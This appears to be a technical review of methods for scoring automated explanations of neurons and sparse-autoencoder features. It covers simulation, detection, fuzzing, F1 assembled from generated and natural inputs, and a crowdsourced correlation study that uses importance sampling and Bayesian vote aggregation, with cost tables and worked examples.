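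This is weaker than showing that the order stays the same. When Chen tried his criterion on artificial rankings, it detected a problem only once the position clue made up at least 60% of the mix. The test also used only one scoring model and one SAE. In a related test, the highest-scoring explanation was the same on both sets of texts for 36 of the 49 features. But two halves of the same set disagreed about as often as the two sets did, so there were too few texts to tell whether the clue had changed the choice.

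Chen wrote this October 2026 preprint alone, and its code is due for release only on publication. He worked out how to remove the clues from fuzzing by giving inactive texts marks copied from active ones, but did not test this.

### Prices in 2026

TypeSafe AI sells access to Jev and charges only for input tokens, at $0.042 per million. Chen says he has no affiliation with the company and received no funding from it. The table compares Jev's cost per 100,000 features with the earlier estimates for Llama 70B.

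| Test | Jev, 640 tokens per feature | Jev, 100 texts of 32 tokens | Llama 70B, 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ten levels | $444 | $2,222 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, two levels | $186 | $931 | $3,600 |
| Detection | $7 | $58 | $588 |

The $444 figure follows from Chen's token counts. The Llama price for simulation is for the all-at-once method. Jev can rate how strongly each token fits the explanation on a ten-level scale, or use two levels to mark only whether it fits. Two levels cost less because Jev processes the description of every level again for each token. On the GPT-2 neurons, the two-level version scored about 0.019 lower than the ten-level version, a drop of roughly half Jev's lead over GPT-4.

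Detection appears to be ten times cheaper with Jev than with Llama, but this compares a 2026 price with a 2024 estimate, and current language models might be better or cheaper than those in the estimate. The results also may not extend to models similar to Jev, since two open models of the same type did no better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones.

### How much the corpus and the examples matter

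Even without clues in the data, a score can depend on which texts the researchers happen to choose. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this in July 2026 with SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and changed one part of the evaluation at a time:

- the corpus (web text from the Pile or C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
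- the examples, with five random draws of ten texts from each feature's top 100
- the model that writes the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation
- the type of SAE, with three architectures

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. For detection, it judged ten active and ten inactive texts per feature.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the conditions change. A value near 0 means that a feature's score under one condition is almost useless for predicting its score under another. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first, then Apertus.

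| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Changing the corpus or the examples made all three scores unreliable. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical explanations. Their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

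The choice of corpus accounted for 60% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia and 46% on Apertus, compared with 1% and 15% for the type of SAE. The shares in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table, but in both the corpus accounts for much more than the SAE type. Some of this effect is legitimate, since a feature for programming should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which this can't explain because both are general web text.

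Rankings were just as unstable. The ten best features by simulation or detection overlapped from one draw of texts to the next about as little as two lists of ten picked at random from 250, which would share 0.4 features on average. Paraphrasing the explanations while keeping the same texts left about nine of the ten unchanged on Apertus.

Several details make these results harder to generalise:

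- Detection used only 20 texts per feature. If the scoring model is right 80% of the time, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 0.09. The scores of different Pythia features had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06 in each draw, so there was little real difference to measure.
- Average fuzzing scores on Pythia were between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above guessing. Fuzzing could hardly be reliable in this setup, and this may not apply to the stored runs on Neuronpedia, where language models averaged 0.838.
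- The printed prompt for simulation asks for one number per text, although the paper describes predictions for each token. The average simulation score on Pythia also ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Chance should move an average over some 240 features by only about 0.02, so something else may have changed between draws.

These problems weaken the case against simulation and fuzzing in general, but they matter less for anyone using a similarly small test. For example, *Group-SAE* (2024), a paper on training one SAE for several layers, compares SAEs by detection and fuzzing on 64 random features each. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, two such averages must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

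### Comparing explanations on identical texts

Detection and fuzzing scores are most useful for comparing explanations on the same texts with the same scoring model. Any clue in the texts is then available for every explanation, and an unusually easy or difficult set affects them all. The results for wording and explaining model in van der Ben and colleagues' table support this for detection, which was much more reliable when the texts stayed fixed. Scores from papers that used different texts are not comparable in this way.

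A baseline is still necessary because using identical texts can inflate every explanation's score equally. Chen proposes an explanation-free baseline, which would include always answering "None" for SAEBench and counting the marks for fuzzing. Swapping in explanations from other features should lower the score to this baseline or below.

Scoring two explanations on the same texts doesn't solve the problem of rare activations. Suppose one explanation causes no false alarms and a broader one causes them on 0.2% of inactive texts. If the feature activates on 0.2% of texts, the broader explanation's precision would be about 0.5, compared with 1.00 for the other. But with 100 inactive texts, there is an 82% chance that the broader explanation causes no false alarms, and the two would look equally good. Comparing detection scores can show which explanation better separates typical active texts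 from typical inactive ones, but it can't rule out that the higher-scoring explanation is far too broad.

For comparisons between features or SAEs, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several draws of examples and reporting how well the scores agree. Detection is cheap enough for this. At the older Llama prices, five draws of 100 texts would cost about $2,900 per 100,000 features, while one round of all-at-once simulation would cost $3,600.

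## F1 assembled from two separate measurements

Detection can fail to flag a far too broad explanation because the random texts it uses seldom contain a rare concept. Generated texts avoid this problem, so researchers can measure recall on ordinary text and precision on generated text, then combine the two as F1.

Jing Huang and colleagues took this approach in their 2023 paper *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* to check the explanations GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's study.

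### Recall from real text, precision from generated text

Huang and colleagues treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. They counted any activation above zero as active. They drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's post gives a lower total, just over 1,000.)

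GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. Precision is the share of these phrases that activate the neuron. For the explanation "days of the week", the word "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class activated the neuron, but "Thursday" at the start of a sentence about grocery shopping did not.

To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 which of them fit the explanation. One of their example prompts lists 20 words and asks which are related to colour, and GPT-3.5 picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue". If all 20 words had activated the neuron, the explanation's recall would be 5 / 20 = 0.25. Judging a whole list in one prompt keeps API costs low, but the prompt omits the sentences the words came from, so GPT-3.5 cannot distinguish the colour "brown" from the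 surname.

Huang and colleagues checked the data by hand and found that over 95% of the sentences were valid. Most mistakes involved explanations about spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't receive the individual letters in a token. The researchers used a simple program to label those cases, and they removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

The explanations averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the real ones contained information about their neurons. Although the real explanations were among the best by simulation score, the neurons failed to activate on over a third of the phrases that should have activated them, and half of the activations the researchers examined were on words outside the explanation.

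The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. All 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is usually weak. Still, within this range, a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation. The F1 of a single neuron is also noisy, because a precision of 0.64 measured on 20 phrases has a standard error of about 0.11. The average F1 across neurons is much more reliable than the individual scores.

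Huang and colleagues also tested whether an explanation describes a group of neurons better than a single one. They trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of activations. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar. But 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing neurons by their explanations.

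### Errors that simulation missed

Huang and colleagues use an example to compare their test with simulation. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the five random excerpts used in simulation have only about a 0.5% chance of including one. If a model instead lists examples of the explanation, about half will be "2001", so the measured precision will be about 0.50.

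The recall errors were more varied. Among 100 explanations with such errors, at least six were for neurons that also activated on the opposite of the concept. One neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it activated about as strongly on words for big or major changes. In most cases, the additional words that activated the neuron were unrelated to the explanation, though they often formed a coherent concept of their own, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

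Sometimes the two kinds of error together suggest a better explanation. The "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it did not activate on days without a preceding "on". The preceding word was evidently part of what the neuron responded to.

Vague explanations are harder to score. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's data contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That explanation could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. A broad reading tends to lower precision, because GPT-3.5 lists more foods that don't activate the neuron, and it raises recall, because more of the activating words fit. The example prompts may encourage different readings, since the recall prompt asks which words are "related to" the definition, while the precision prompt asks for examples of it.

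### Generating the inputs that contain the concept

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues also used generated inputs for vision models in *CoSy*, which compares generated images with ordinary ones. To measure precision from this comparison, one would set an activation threshold and count the generated images on which the neuron exceeds it.

Kopf and colleagues tested the method on output neurons of four image classifiers, where the correct explanation is the name of the class. They chose 50 classes per classifier and generated 50 images of each. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance level. The score therefore distinguishes a correct explanation from an unrelated one, but the test is easy because it includes no explanations that are slightly too broad or too narrow.

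Oikarinen and colleagues list SAND, a 2025 method for describing vision neurons, as the only earlier work that measured precision on generated images. The SAND study also had human raters judge highly activating images, which roughly measures recall. It therefore had both measurements needed for an F1 score, but Oikarinen and colleagues list them as separate evaluations.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generate texts without using an explanation. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate an SAE feature, ask it to write ten similar ones, and define the feature's sensitivity as the share of these that activate it. Sensitivity is a form of precision in which the example texts define the concept. Because no explanation is involved, a low value suggests a problem with the feature. In early trials, adding an automated explanation to the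 prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the explanations were too general.

Of 2,061 features tested from a million-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. But 82 of those had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may be due to chance. If each of the 1,347 features had an 80% chance of activating on each of the ten texts used to measure its sensitivity, about 44 would still fail on at least five. Chance cannot explain the 23 lowest results in the same way.

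A feature might also fail because the generated texts don't resemble the examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features with real activating examples. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

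These results don't cover rare features. Tian and colleagues required each feature to have at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples to keep activating it after being cut short. These requirements excluded 79% of the features they sampled from this SAE.

High precision alone is not enough. Earlier work showed that inputs matching a neuron's label reliably activate it. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) describes this as half of the job and also measures how often the neuron activates on other inputs. The paper treats the neuron as the classifier, so it calls the earlier result recall and the missing half precision, the reverse of the names in this report.

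### Incomplete negatives and unusual positives

The ordinary images used as negatives may contain the concept, which distorts F1. Suppose a researcher adds 100 generated lizard pictures to the usual 50,000 images, and 30 of them activate the unit, the same share as for real lizards. If only the generated pictures count as lizards, recall on the combined set drops from 0.92 to 0.23, and F1 from 0.45 to 0.26.

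Such missing labels hardly change the scores in *CoSy*, which is also why those scores fail the missing labels test. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by computing precision without negatives and labeling the real activating texts directly to measure recall.

Generated inputs are not a random sample of the natural inputs that contain the concept, which is a problem for their design too. In all four classifiers that Kopf and colleagues tested, the median activation was slightly higher on generated images than on natural images of the same class, though the difference was small compared with its spread. Tian and colleagues found that 27.9% of pairs of generated texts shared at least two consecutive tokens leading up to the activation, compared with 18.0% of pairs of real examples. Generated lists also distort frequencies. If GPT-3.5 lists 20 colours, "magenta" counts as much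 as "red", although "red" is much more common in ordinary text.

A modest preference in the generator can have a large effect. Suppose 100 of the 300 real lizards are green, and the unit activates on 90 of the green ones and none of the others. Its precision is 0.30. If a generator makes 80% of its lizards green, the measured precision will be

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Combining this precision with the recall of 0.90 from natural images gives an F1 of 0.80, but the correct value is 0.45. The precision and recall are each accurate for the inputs they were measured on, but the combined F1 isn't accurate for either set.

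Recall and precision from a single dataset also determine how common the concept is, which provides a check:

Concept rate = recall × activation rate / precision = 0.90 × 0.002 / 0.72 = 0.0025

This would mean 125 lizards in 50,000 images. If a labelled sample suggests there are closer to 300, the generated lizards must differ from the natural ones in some way that affects the unit's response.

### Combining other pairs of metrics

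To compute F1 with fewer human labels, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall with crowd workers and precision on generated inputs. In the lizard example, this would take 100 human judgements for recall and perhaps 100 more to check the generated pictures, instead of 50,000. They also suggest having a model label all natural and generated inputs, so that natural inputs with the concept no longer count as negatives.

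They went on to test whether harmonic means of other metrics could work as well as F1. The idea is to pair a metric that detects overly broad explanations with one that detects overly narrow ones. If an error leaves one of the two at 1 and lowers the other to s, their harmonic mean is

2s / (1 + s)

For example, with a rare concept and an ideal unit, doubling the number of concept labels leaves balanced accuracy close to 1 but lowers the version of balanced accuracy that treats the unit as the classifier to 0.75. Their harmonic mean falls to 0.86. Recall and AUC both stay near 1 here, so their harmonic mean does too.

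The table shows how often each combined score fell for hidden neurons of ResNet-50 in the two label tests. The ranking columns show how well each score picked the right concepts for output units of ViT-B-16 from a list that included single classes and groups of classes.

| Combination | Missing labels | Extra labels | Ranking, dataset labels | Ranking, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision (F1) | 100% | 100% | 0.876 | 0.699 |
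| Both versions of balanced accuracy | 90.8% | 100% | 0.889 | 0.704 |
| Both versions of AUC | 89.1% | 99.9% | 0.898 | 0.655 |
| Precision and balanced accuracy | 64.4% | 100% | 0.868 | 0.714 |
| Recall and AUC with the unit as classifier | 100% | 87.0% | 0.889 | 0.008 |
| Recall and AUC | 100% | 17.3% | 0.708 | 0.613 |
| Correlation alone | 100% | 100% | 0.940 | 0.703 |

Only F1 and the combination of both balanced accuracies stayed above 90% in both label tests. The balanced accuracies ranked slightly higher, but they don't reduce the number of labels needed, because computing them on natural data requires the same concept rate as F1.

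The cheapest combination to measure would be recall and AUC, with the unit treated as the classifier for the AUC. Raters could provide the recall, and generated images could provide the AUC, as in *CoSy*. This combination ranked concepts well with the dataset's labels, but its score fell to 0.008 with SigLIP's labels, where recall alone scored 0.576 and this version of AUC alone scored 0.544. Oikarinen and colleagues don't explain why the combination did so much worse. It could be an artefact of the calculation, but anyone planning to use the combination should find the cause first.

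They also computed both parts of every combination from the same inputs and labels. The experiments therefore test the harmonic mean formula, but not taking one part from natural inputs and the other from generated ones.

### F1 from recall and two rates

Researchers can avoid mixing distributions by estimating how common the concept is in the original dataset. Let R be recall, α the activation rate and γ the concept rate. Precision is then R × α / γ, as shown earlier, and the other scores follow from the same three numbers:

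F1 = 2 × R × α / (α + γ)

IoU = R × α / (α + γ − R × α)

Correlation = (R − γ) × √(α / (γ × (1 − α) × (1 − γ)))

The last formula applies only when activations are either on or off. (Oikarinen and colleagues use γ in their own algebra for the share of inputs with both activation and concept, so their formulas look different.)

For the lizard unit, R is 0.90, α is 0.002 and γ is 0.006:

F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.006) = 0.45

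Only R and γ need labels. A researcher can measure R on the active inputs and γ on a random sample of the whole dataset. The concept rate γ doesn't depend on the unit, so if 20 units have the explanation "lizards", the researcher needs only one estimate of γ but must measure R for each unit.

Recall already sets an upper limit on F1, even before anyone estimates γ. The share of inputs with both concept and activation is R × α, and γ cannot be less than that. Therefore

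F1 ≤ 2R / (1 + R)

F1 can be at most 0.95 when recall is 0.90, and at most 0.33 when recall is 0.20. A researcher can therefore reject explanations with low recall without searching for the concept elsewhere. An estimated γ below R × α would imply an impossible precision above 1, so at least one estimate must be wrong.

Estimating γ still takes many labels when the concept is rare. If γ is 0.6%, estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value requires labels for about 16,600 randomly chosen images. Labelling each image once would cost about $200 at the crowdsourcing price quoted earlier, and the workers' errors would make the estimate far too high. The obvious solution is to have a model label the images.

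### How false positives distort the estimate

A model's false positives also inflate γ. If the model finds every lizard but also sees lizards in a share f of the other images, its estimated concept rate is

Estimated γ = γ + f × (1 − γ)

With f = 1%, the estimate rises from 0.6% to 1.6%, and F1 falls from 0.45 to 0.20. In the table below, recall stays at 0.90 because careful raters have labelled the active images separately.

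| False-positive rate | Estimated concept rate | Precision | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 5.6% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Missed lizards affect F1 much less. If a model missed 10% of them and made no false positives, F1 would rise only from 0.45 to 0.49.

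The error in F1 is larger for rarer concepts. Suppose an ideal unit and its concept both have a rate of 0.01%. The correct F1 is 1, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% reduces it to 0.17.

If the false-positive rate were the same for every explanation, the ranking might not change. In the earlier comparison, "lizards" had an F1 of 0.45 and "reptiles" had 0.15. With a 1% false-positive rate for both, they would score 0.20 and 0.11, so the better explanation would still score higher. But some concepts are harder to label than others. If the model labelled reptiles perfectly but had a false-positive rate above about 1.7% for lizards, "reptiles" would score higher.

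Error rates of this size are realistic. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for scoring descriptions of features, compares several models' text ratings with GPT-4o's. A rating of 0 means that the concept is absent, 1 that the text partly expresses it, and 2 that it is clearly present. Of 243,233 texts that GPT-4o rated 0, GPT-4o mini agreed on 93.4%, a compressed Llama 3.3 70B on 88.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B on 82.0%.

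These figures don't translate directly into false-positive rates, because some disagreements were about partly expressed concepts and GPT-4o is not always right. But if GPT-4o mini gave a rating of 2 in only a tenth of its disagreements, its false-positive rate would be about 0.7%, higher than the true rate of lizards. Newer models may do better, but when a concept appears in fewer than 1% of texts, they need to be very accurate on the texts without it. Researchers can use a small set of trusted labels to correct the estimated rate instead of looking for a perfect labeller.

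### Separate parts or a single score

Two explanations can both have an F1 of 0.45 but need opposite corrections. The lizard explanation has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.30, so it needs to be narrower. An explanation with a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.90 would need to be broader.

Puri and colleagues keep such differences visible by reporting four scores:

- Clarity compares a feature's activations on texts generated from its description with its activations on random natural texts.
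- Responsiveness compares activations on natural texts with and without the concept.
- Purity measures how reliably strong activations pick out natural texts that contain the concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept, so it is a causal test.

Clarity is closest to precision, because it tests whether inputs that fit the description activate the feature. Purity is closest to recall. It is the average, over all activation thresholds, of the share of active texts that contain the concept. For clarity and responsiveness, Puri and colleagues use |2 × AUC − 1|, which ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. They exclude texts rated 1 when computing responsiveness and purity.

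One of their examples is a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". Natural texts that activate it contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about ordinary ones, which don't activate the feature. Another feature's description covers its main concept, but the feature also responds to other things, so its purity is low. A single score would be low for both features and wouldn't show that the first description needs to be narrower and the second is incomplete.

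Selecting descriptions by simulation score can also miss weaknesses that are visible in the separate scores. Puri and colleagues examined Choi and colleagues' descriptions for 1,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that high simulation scores did not ensure a good F1. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a later paper on describing features in a structured language, also uses the four scores from *FADE*.

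Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, combine two parts into one score. Their agent, DAFI, writes and revises explanations of SAE features. For each explanation of what activates a feature, a language model writes prompts that should activate it and closely related prompts that shouldn't. Coverage is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of the second group that doesn't. The input score is their harmonic mean:

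Input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

This score requires no corpus search, and the same model writes the prompts for both halves. On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that explains only what activates a feature. DAFI revises its explanations using feedback from this score, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

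Coverage is precision measured on generated inputs, but boundary rejection is not recall. Suppose a unit activates equally often on lizards and fire hydrants, and its explanation is "lizards". The boundary prompts might mention snakes, frogs and crocodiles, none of which activate the unit. Coverage and boundary rejection could then both be 1, although recall is 0.50. Boundary rejection can show that an explanation is too narrow if related concepts also activate the unit. Finding an unrelated second concept requires looking at inputs that activate the unit.

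A harmonic mean can also hide a weak part. Coverage of 1.00 with boundary rejection of 0.67 gives about the same input score as 0.80 for both. Liu and colleagues guard against this by requiring both parts to reach 0.80 before an explanation passes, and the agent uses the separate results to decide what to revise. For groups of features, they average each part across the features, then take the harmonic mean. The result is never lower than the average of the features' own scores. In an extreme case, if one feature has full coverage and no rejection and another has the reverse, both score 0, but the group scores 0.50.

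A single score is useful for automatically choosing the best of many explanations for the same unit, provided both parts were measured on the same inputs, or at least in the same way for every candidate. Separate scores are better for repairing an explanation, and for measurements taken from different kinds of input, where the combined number has no clear meaning. Researchers who report an F1 based on the concept rate can also publish R, α and γ, so that others can recalculate it with a better estimate of γ.

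## A crowdsourced study that chose which images to label

Estimating a concept rate of 0.6% from random images takes about 16,600 labels, most of them for images unrelated to either the unit or the concept. In *Beyond Top Activations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Oikarinen and colleagues instead chose images separately for each explanation. They had raters label the images most likely to affect the score, then corrected the estimate for this selection. This let them estimate correlation, one of the few metrics that pass both label tests, from 180 images instead of 50,000.

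### What the labels cost

In each task, workers on Mechanical Turk saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. A task took about 15 seconds. The worker received $0.05 and the platform charged another $0.01, so one rater's label for one image cost $0.004. Having three raters label the whole ImageNet validation set for one explanation would cost

50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600

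The CVPR study paid for three raters on 180 images:

180 × 3 × $0.004 = $2.16

In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues used two raters on 90 images, which cost $0.72.

Even $2.16 can be more than the explanation itself costs. MAIA, a language-model agent that experiments on neurons using generated and edited images, cost about $0.65 in API fees per ResNet-50 neuron and $1.16 per ViT-B-16 neuron.

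### Which images matter for the correlation

Correlation can be written as an average over the dataset. If we standardise activations and labels by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then

Correlation = average of (standardised activation × standardised label)

A uniform random sample can estimate this average, but 84% of random samples of 180 images would contain no example of a given ImageNet class.

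Importance sampling draws some images more often than others and gives each one the weight

Weight = p / q

where p is the image's chance of being drawn under uniform sampling and q is its actual chance. An image that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. The weighted average is correct in expectation for any choice of q that gives every image some chance, but the choice greatly affects how much the estimate varies.

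A standard result in statistics gives the best choice:

q ∝ |standardised activation × standardised label|

With this rule, an image that contributes 100 times as much to the average is drawn 100 times as often and gets a hundredth of the weight. If all the contributions were positive, every draw would give the same estimate.

The rule depends on labels not yet collected, so Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP's pseudo-labels instead. They drew 80% of the images by this rule and 20% uniformly. Each image was therefore at least a fifth as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, so no weight could exceed 5. After raters labeled the chosen images, they used the weighted labels to calculate the mean, then the standard deviation, then the correlation.

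The table applies this design to the lizard unit, assuming that SigLIP recognises every lizard correctly.

| Images | Number | Contribution of each | Expected among 180 draws | Images each draw stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, lizard | 90 | 287.5 | 142.3 | 0.6 |
| Active, no lizard | 10 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 97 |
| Inactive, lizard | 210 | −0.58 | 0.8 | 257 |
| Inactive, no lizard | 49,690 | 0.003 | 36.7 | 1,354 |

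### A weakness with sparse units

The sample in the table is much better than a uniform one, which has a 30% chance of containing any active image. But it still has too few inactive lizards. There is a 44% chance that it contains none, in which case the estimated correlation is about 0.95 instead of 0.52. If it contains one, the estimate is about 0.48.

The optimal rule treats the mean and standard deviation of the labels as known, but in practice they also have to be estimated from the sample, and they depend on the inactive lizards. For this unit, the error of the whole calculation is smallest when about 29% of the draws go to inactive lizards, but the rule gives them less than 1%.

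This matters less for neurons that activate to some degree on most images. Suppose the 90 lizards were six standard deviations above the mean activation, the other 210 were half a standard deviation below it, and the remaining images were on average 0.8 standard deviations away from it. The rule would then give the 210 lizards about 12% of the draws. Oikarinen and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-50 neurons, which they describe as densely activated. SAE features are closer to the on-off lizard unit, so anyone applying the method to them should first check how well it estimates the concept rate.

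When no model that is inexpensive to run can guess the labels, activations alone can guide the sampling. The best version Oikarinen and colleagues tried made q proportional to the squared standardised activation, again mixed with 20% uniform sampling. It did clearly better than uniform sampling but worse than sampling with SigLIP. For the lizard unit, nearly all the draws outside the uniform part would go to the 100 active images, so lizard images that don't activate the unit would have to turn up almost entirely among the 36 images drawn uniformly.

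### How much the sampling saved

To test the sampling without rater errors, Oikarinen and colleagues used ImageNet's own labels. They paired each of the 2,048 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 with the ImageNet class or group of classes that correlated with it most strongly. They treated the correlation over all 50,000 images as the true value, then estimated it from samples and measured the average relative error. For example, an estimate of 0.16 for a true correlation of 0.20 has a relative error of 20%.

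Sampling with SigLIP needed about 13 to 15 times fewer images than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. The first version of the paper reported about 30 times fewer, both in this simulation and with real raters.

The size of the saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The errors below are for 180 images.

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, sampling with SigLIP |
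|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

The error averaged over all the neurons drops from about 55% to 18%. For concepts that SigLIP barely recognises, the method does no better or worse than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling has its smallest errors on these concepts, probably because many are broad groups of classes and therefore common.

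The exact model used to choose the images matters little. The older CLIP raised the error by about 5% in relative terms, and the newer SigLIP 2 lowered it by about 2%.

### More false labels than true ones

Importance sampling estimates the correlation that the same raters would produce if they labelled every image. That correlation can be far from the true one, because choosing better images does not correct the raters' mistakes.

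Oikarinen and colleagues used five neurons in the first version's test with real raters, which produced the 13% error rate in the earlier examples. For the CVPR version, they used ten neurons with 600 images each and nine raters per image, and the error rate was about 23%. All the raters were in the United States and had an approval rate above 98% on more than 10,000 earlier tasks.

If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images and one rater labels each image, a 13% error rate would produce about 6,500 false positives and 43 true positives. A 23% error rate would produce about 11,500 false positives and 38 true positives. At the higher rate, a unit that activates on exactly those 50 images would have a measured correlation of 0.04 instead of 1.

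A majority vote among three raters is not enough to fix this. If each rater is wrong 23% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is still wrong for 13% of images. Labeling the whole dataset would cost $600, and the ideal unit's correlation would still rise only to 0.07.

This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that raters are as likely to see a lizard in a picture of a teapot as in one of a snake. Still, the workers often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 in the test with ten neurons. In the main study, it was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. When three of the researchers rated images for the same ten neurons, their kappa was 0.77, so more careful raters would help. Some disagreement also came from poor explanations. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which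 gives a rater nothing to look for.

### Turning three votes into one label

Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to replace the majority vote with the probability that the concept is present, given the votes. The calculation requires the raters' error rate and a prior, the probability before anyone has voted. Their "uniform" prior is 5% for every image.

Suppose two of three raters say that an image contains a lizard. With a 23% error rate, the probability of these particular votes is

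If there is a lizard: 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.136

If there is no lizard: 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.041

The label is then

0.136 × 0.05 / (0.136 × 0.05 + 0.041 × 0.95) = 0.15

A majority vote would have given 1. Because lizards are rare, the two raters are more likely to have made a mistake than to have seen a real lizard.

The second version of the method replaces the 5% with SigLIP's pseudo-label for the image. In the last two columns, SigLIP's probability of a lizard is fairly high for the first image and near zero for the second.

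| Yes votes out of 3 | Majority | Prior of 5% | SigLIP prior of 90% | SigLIP prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.73 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.997 | 0.04 |

The exact value of the uniform prior hardly matters. Values from 2% to 20% worked well in the tests, because a lower prior shrinks most labels by a similar factor and correlation doesn't depend on scale. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried letting the error rate vary from image to image, which is more realistic, but the results were slightly worse.

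They report that Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of ratings needed to about a third, compared with about a fifth in the first version. Most of the combined reduction comes from choosing which images to label. In a simulation with 23% label noise, uniformly sampling images required 25 times as many ratings as the full method to reach the same error with Bayesian labels, and 40 times as many with majority votes.

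### Two baselines, and an accuracy that got worse

The main study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, from five explanation methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two models. The paper compares the study's cost with the cost of reaching the same accuracy by uniform sampling and majority vote. That baseline costs much less than labelling everything.

| | First version, 2025 | CVPR version, 2026 |
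|---|---|---|
| Measured rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Images and raters per explanation | 90 images, 2 raters | 180 images, 3 raters |
| Cost of 1,000 explanations | $720 | $2,160 |
| Uniform sampling with equal accuracy | $108,000 | $90,000 |
| Complete labelling with three raters | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Stated saving | 150 times | 40 times |
| Expected error, uniform prior | 16% | 25% |
| Expected error, SigLIP prior | 12% | 20% |

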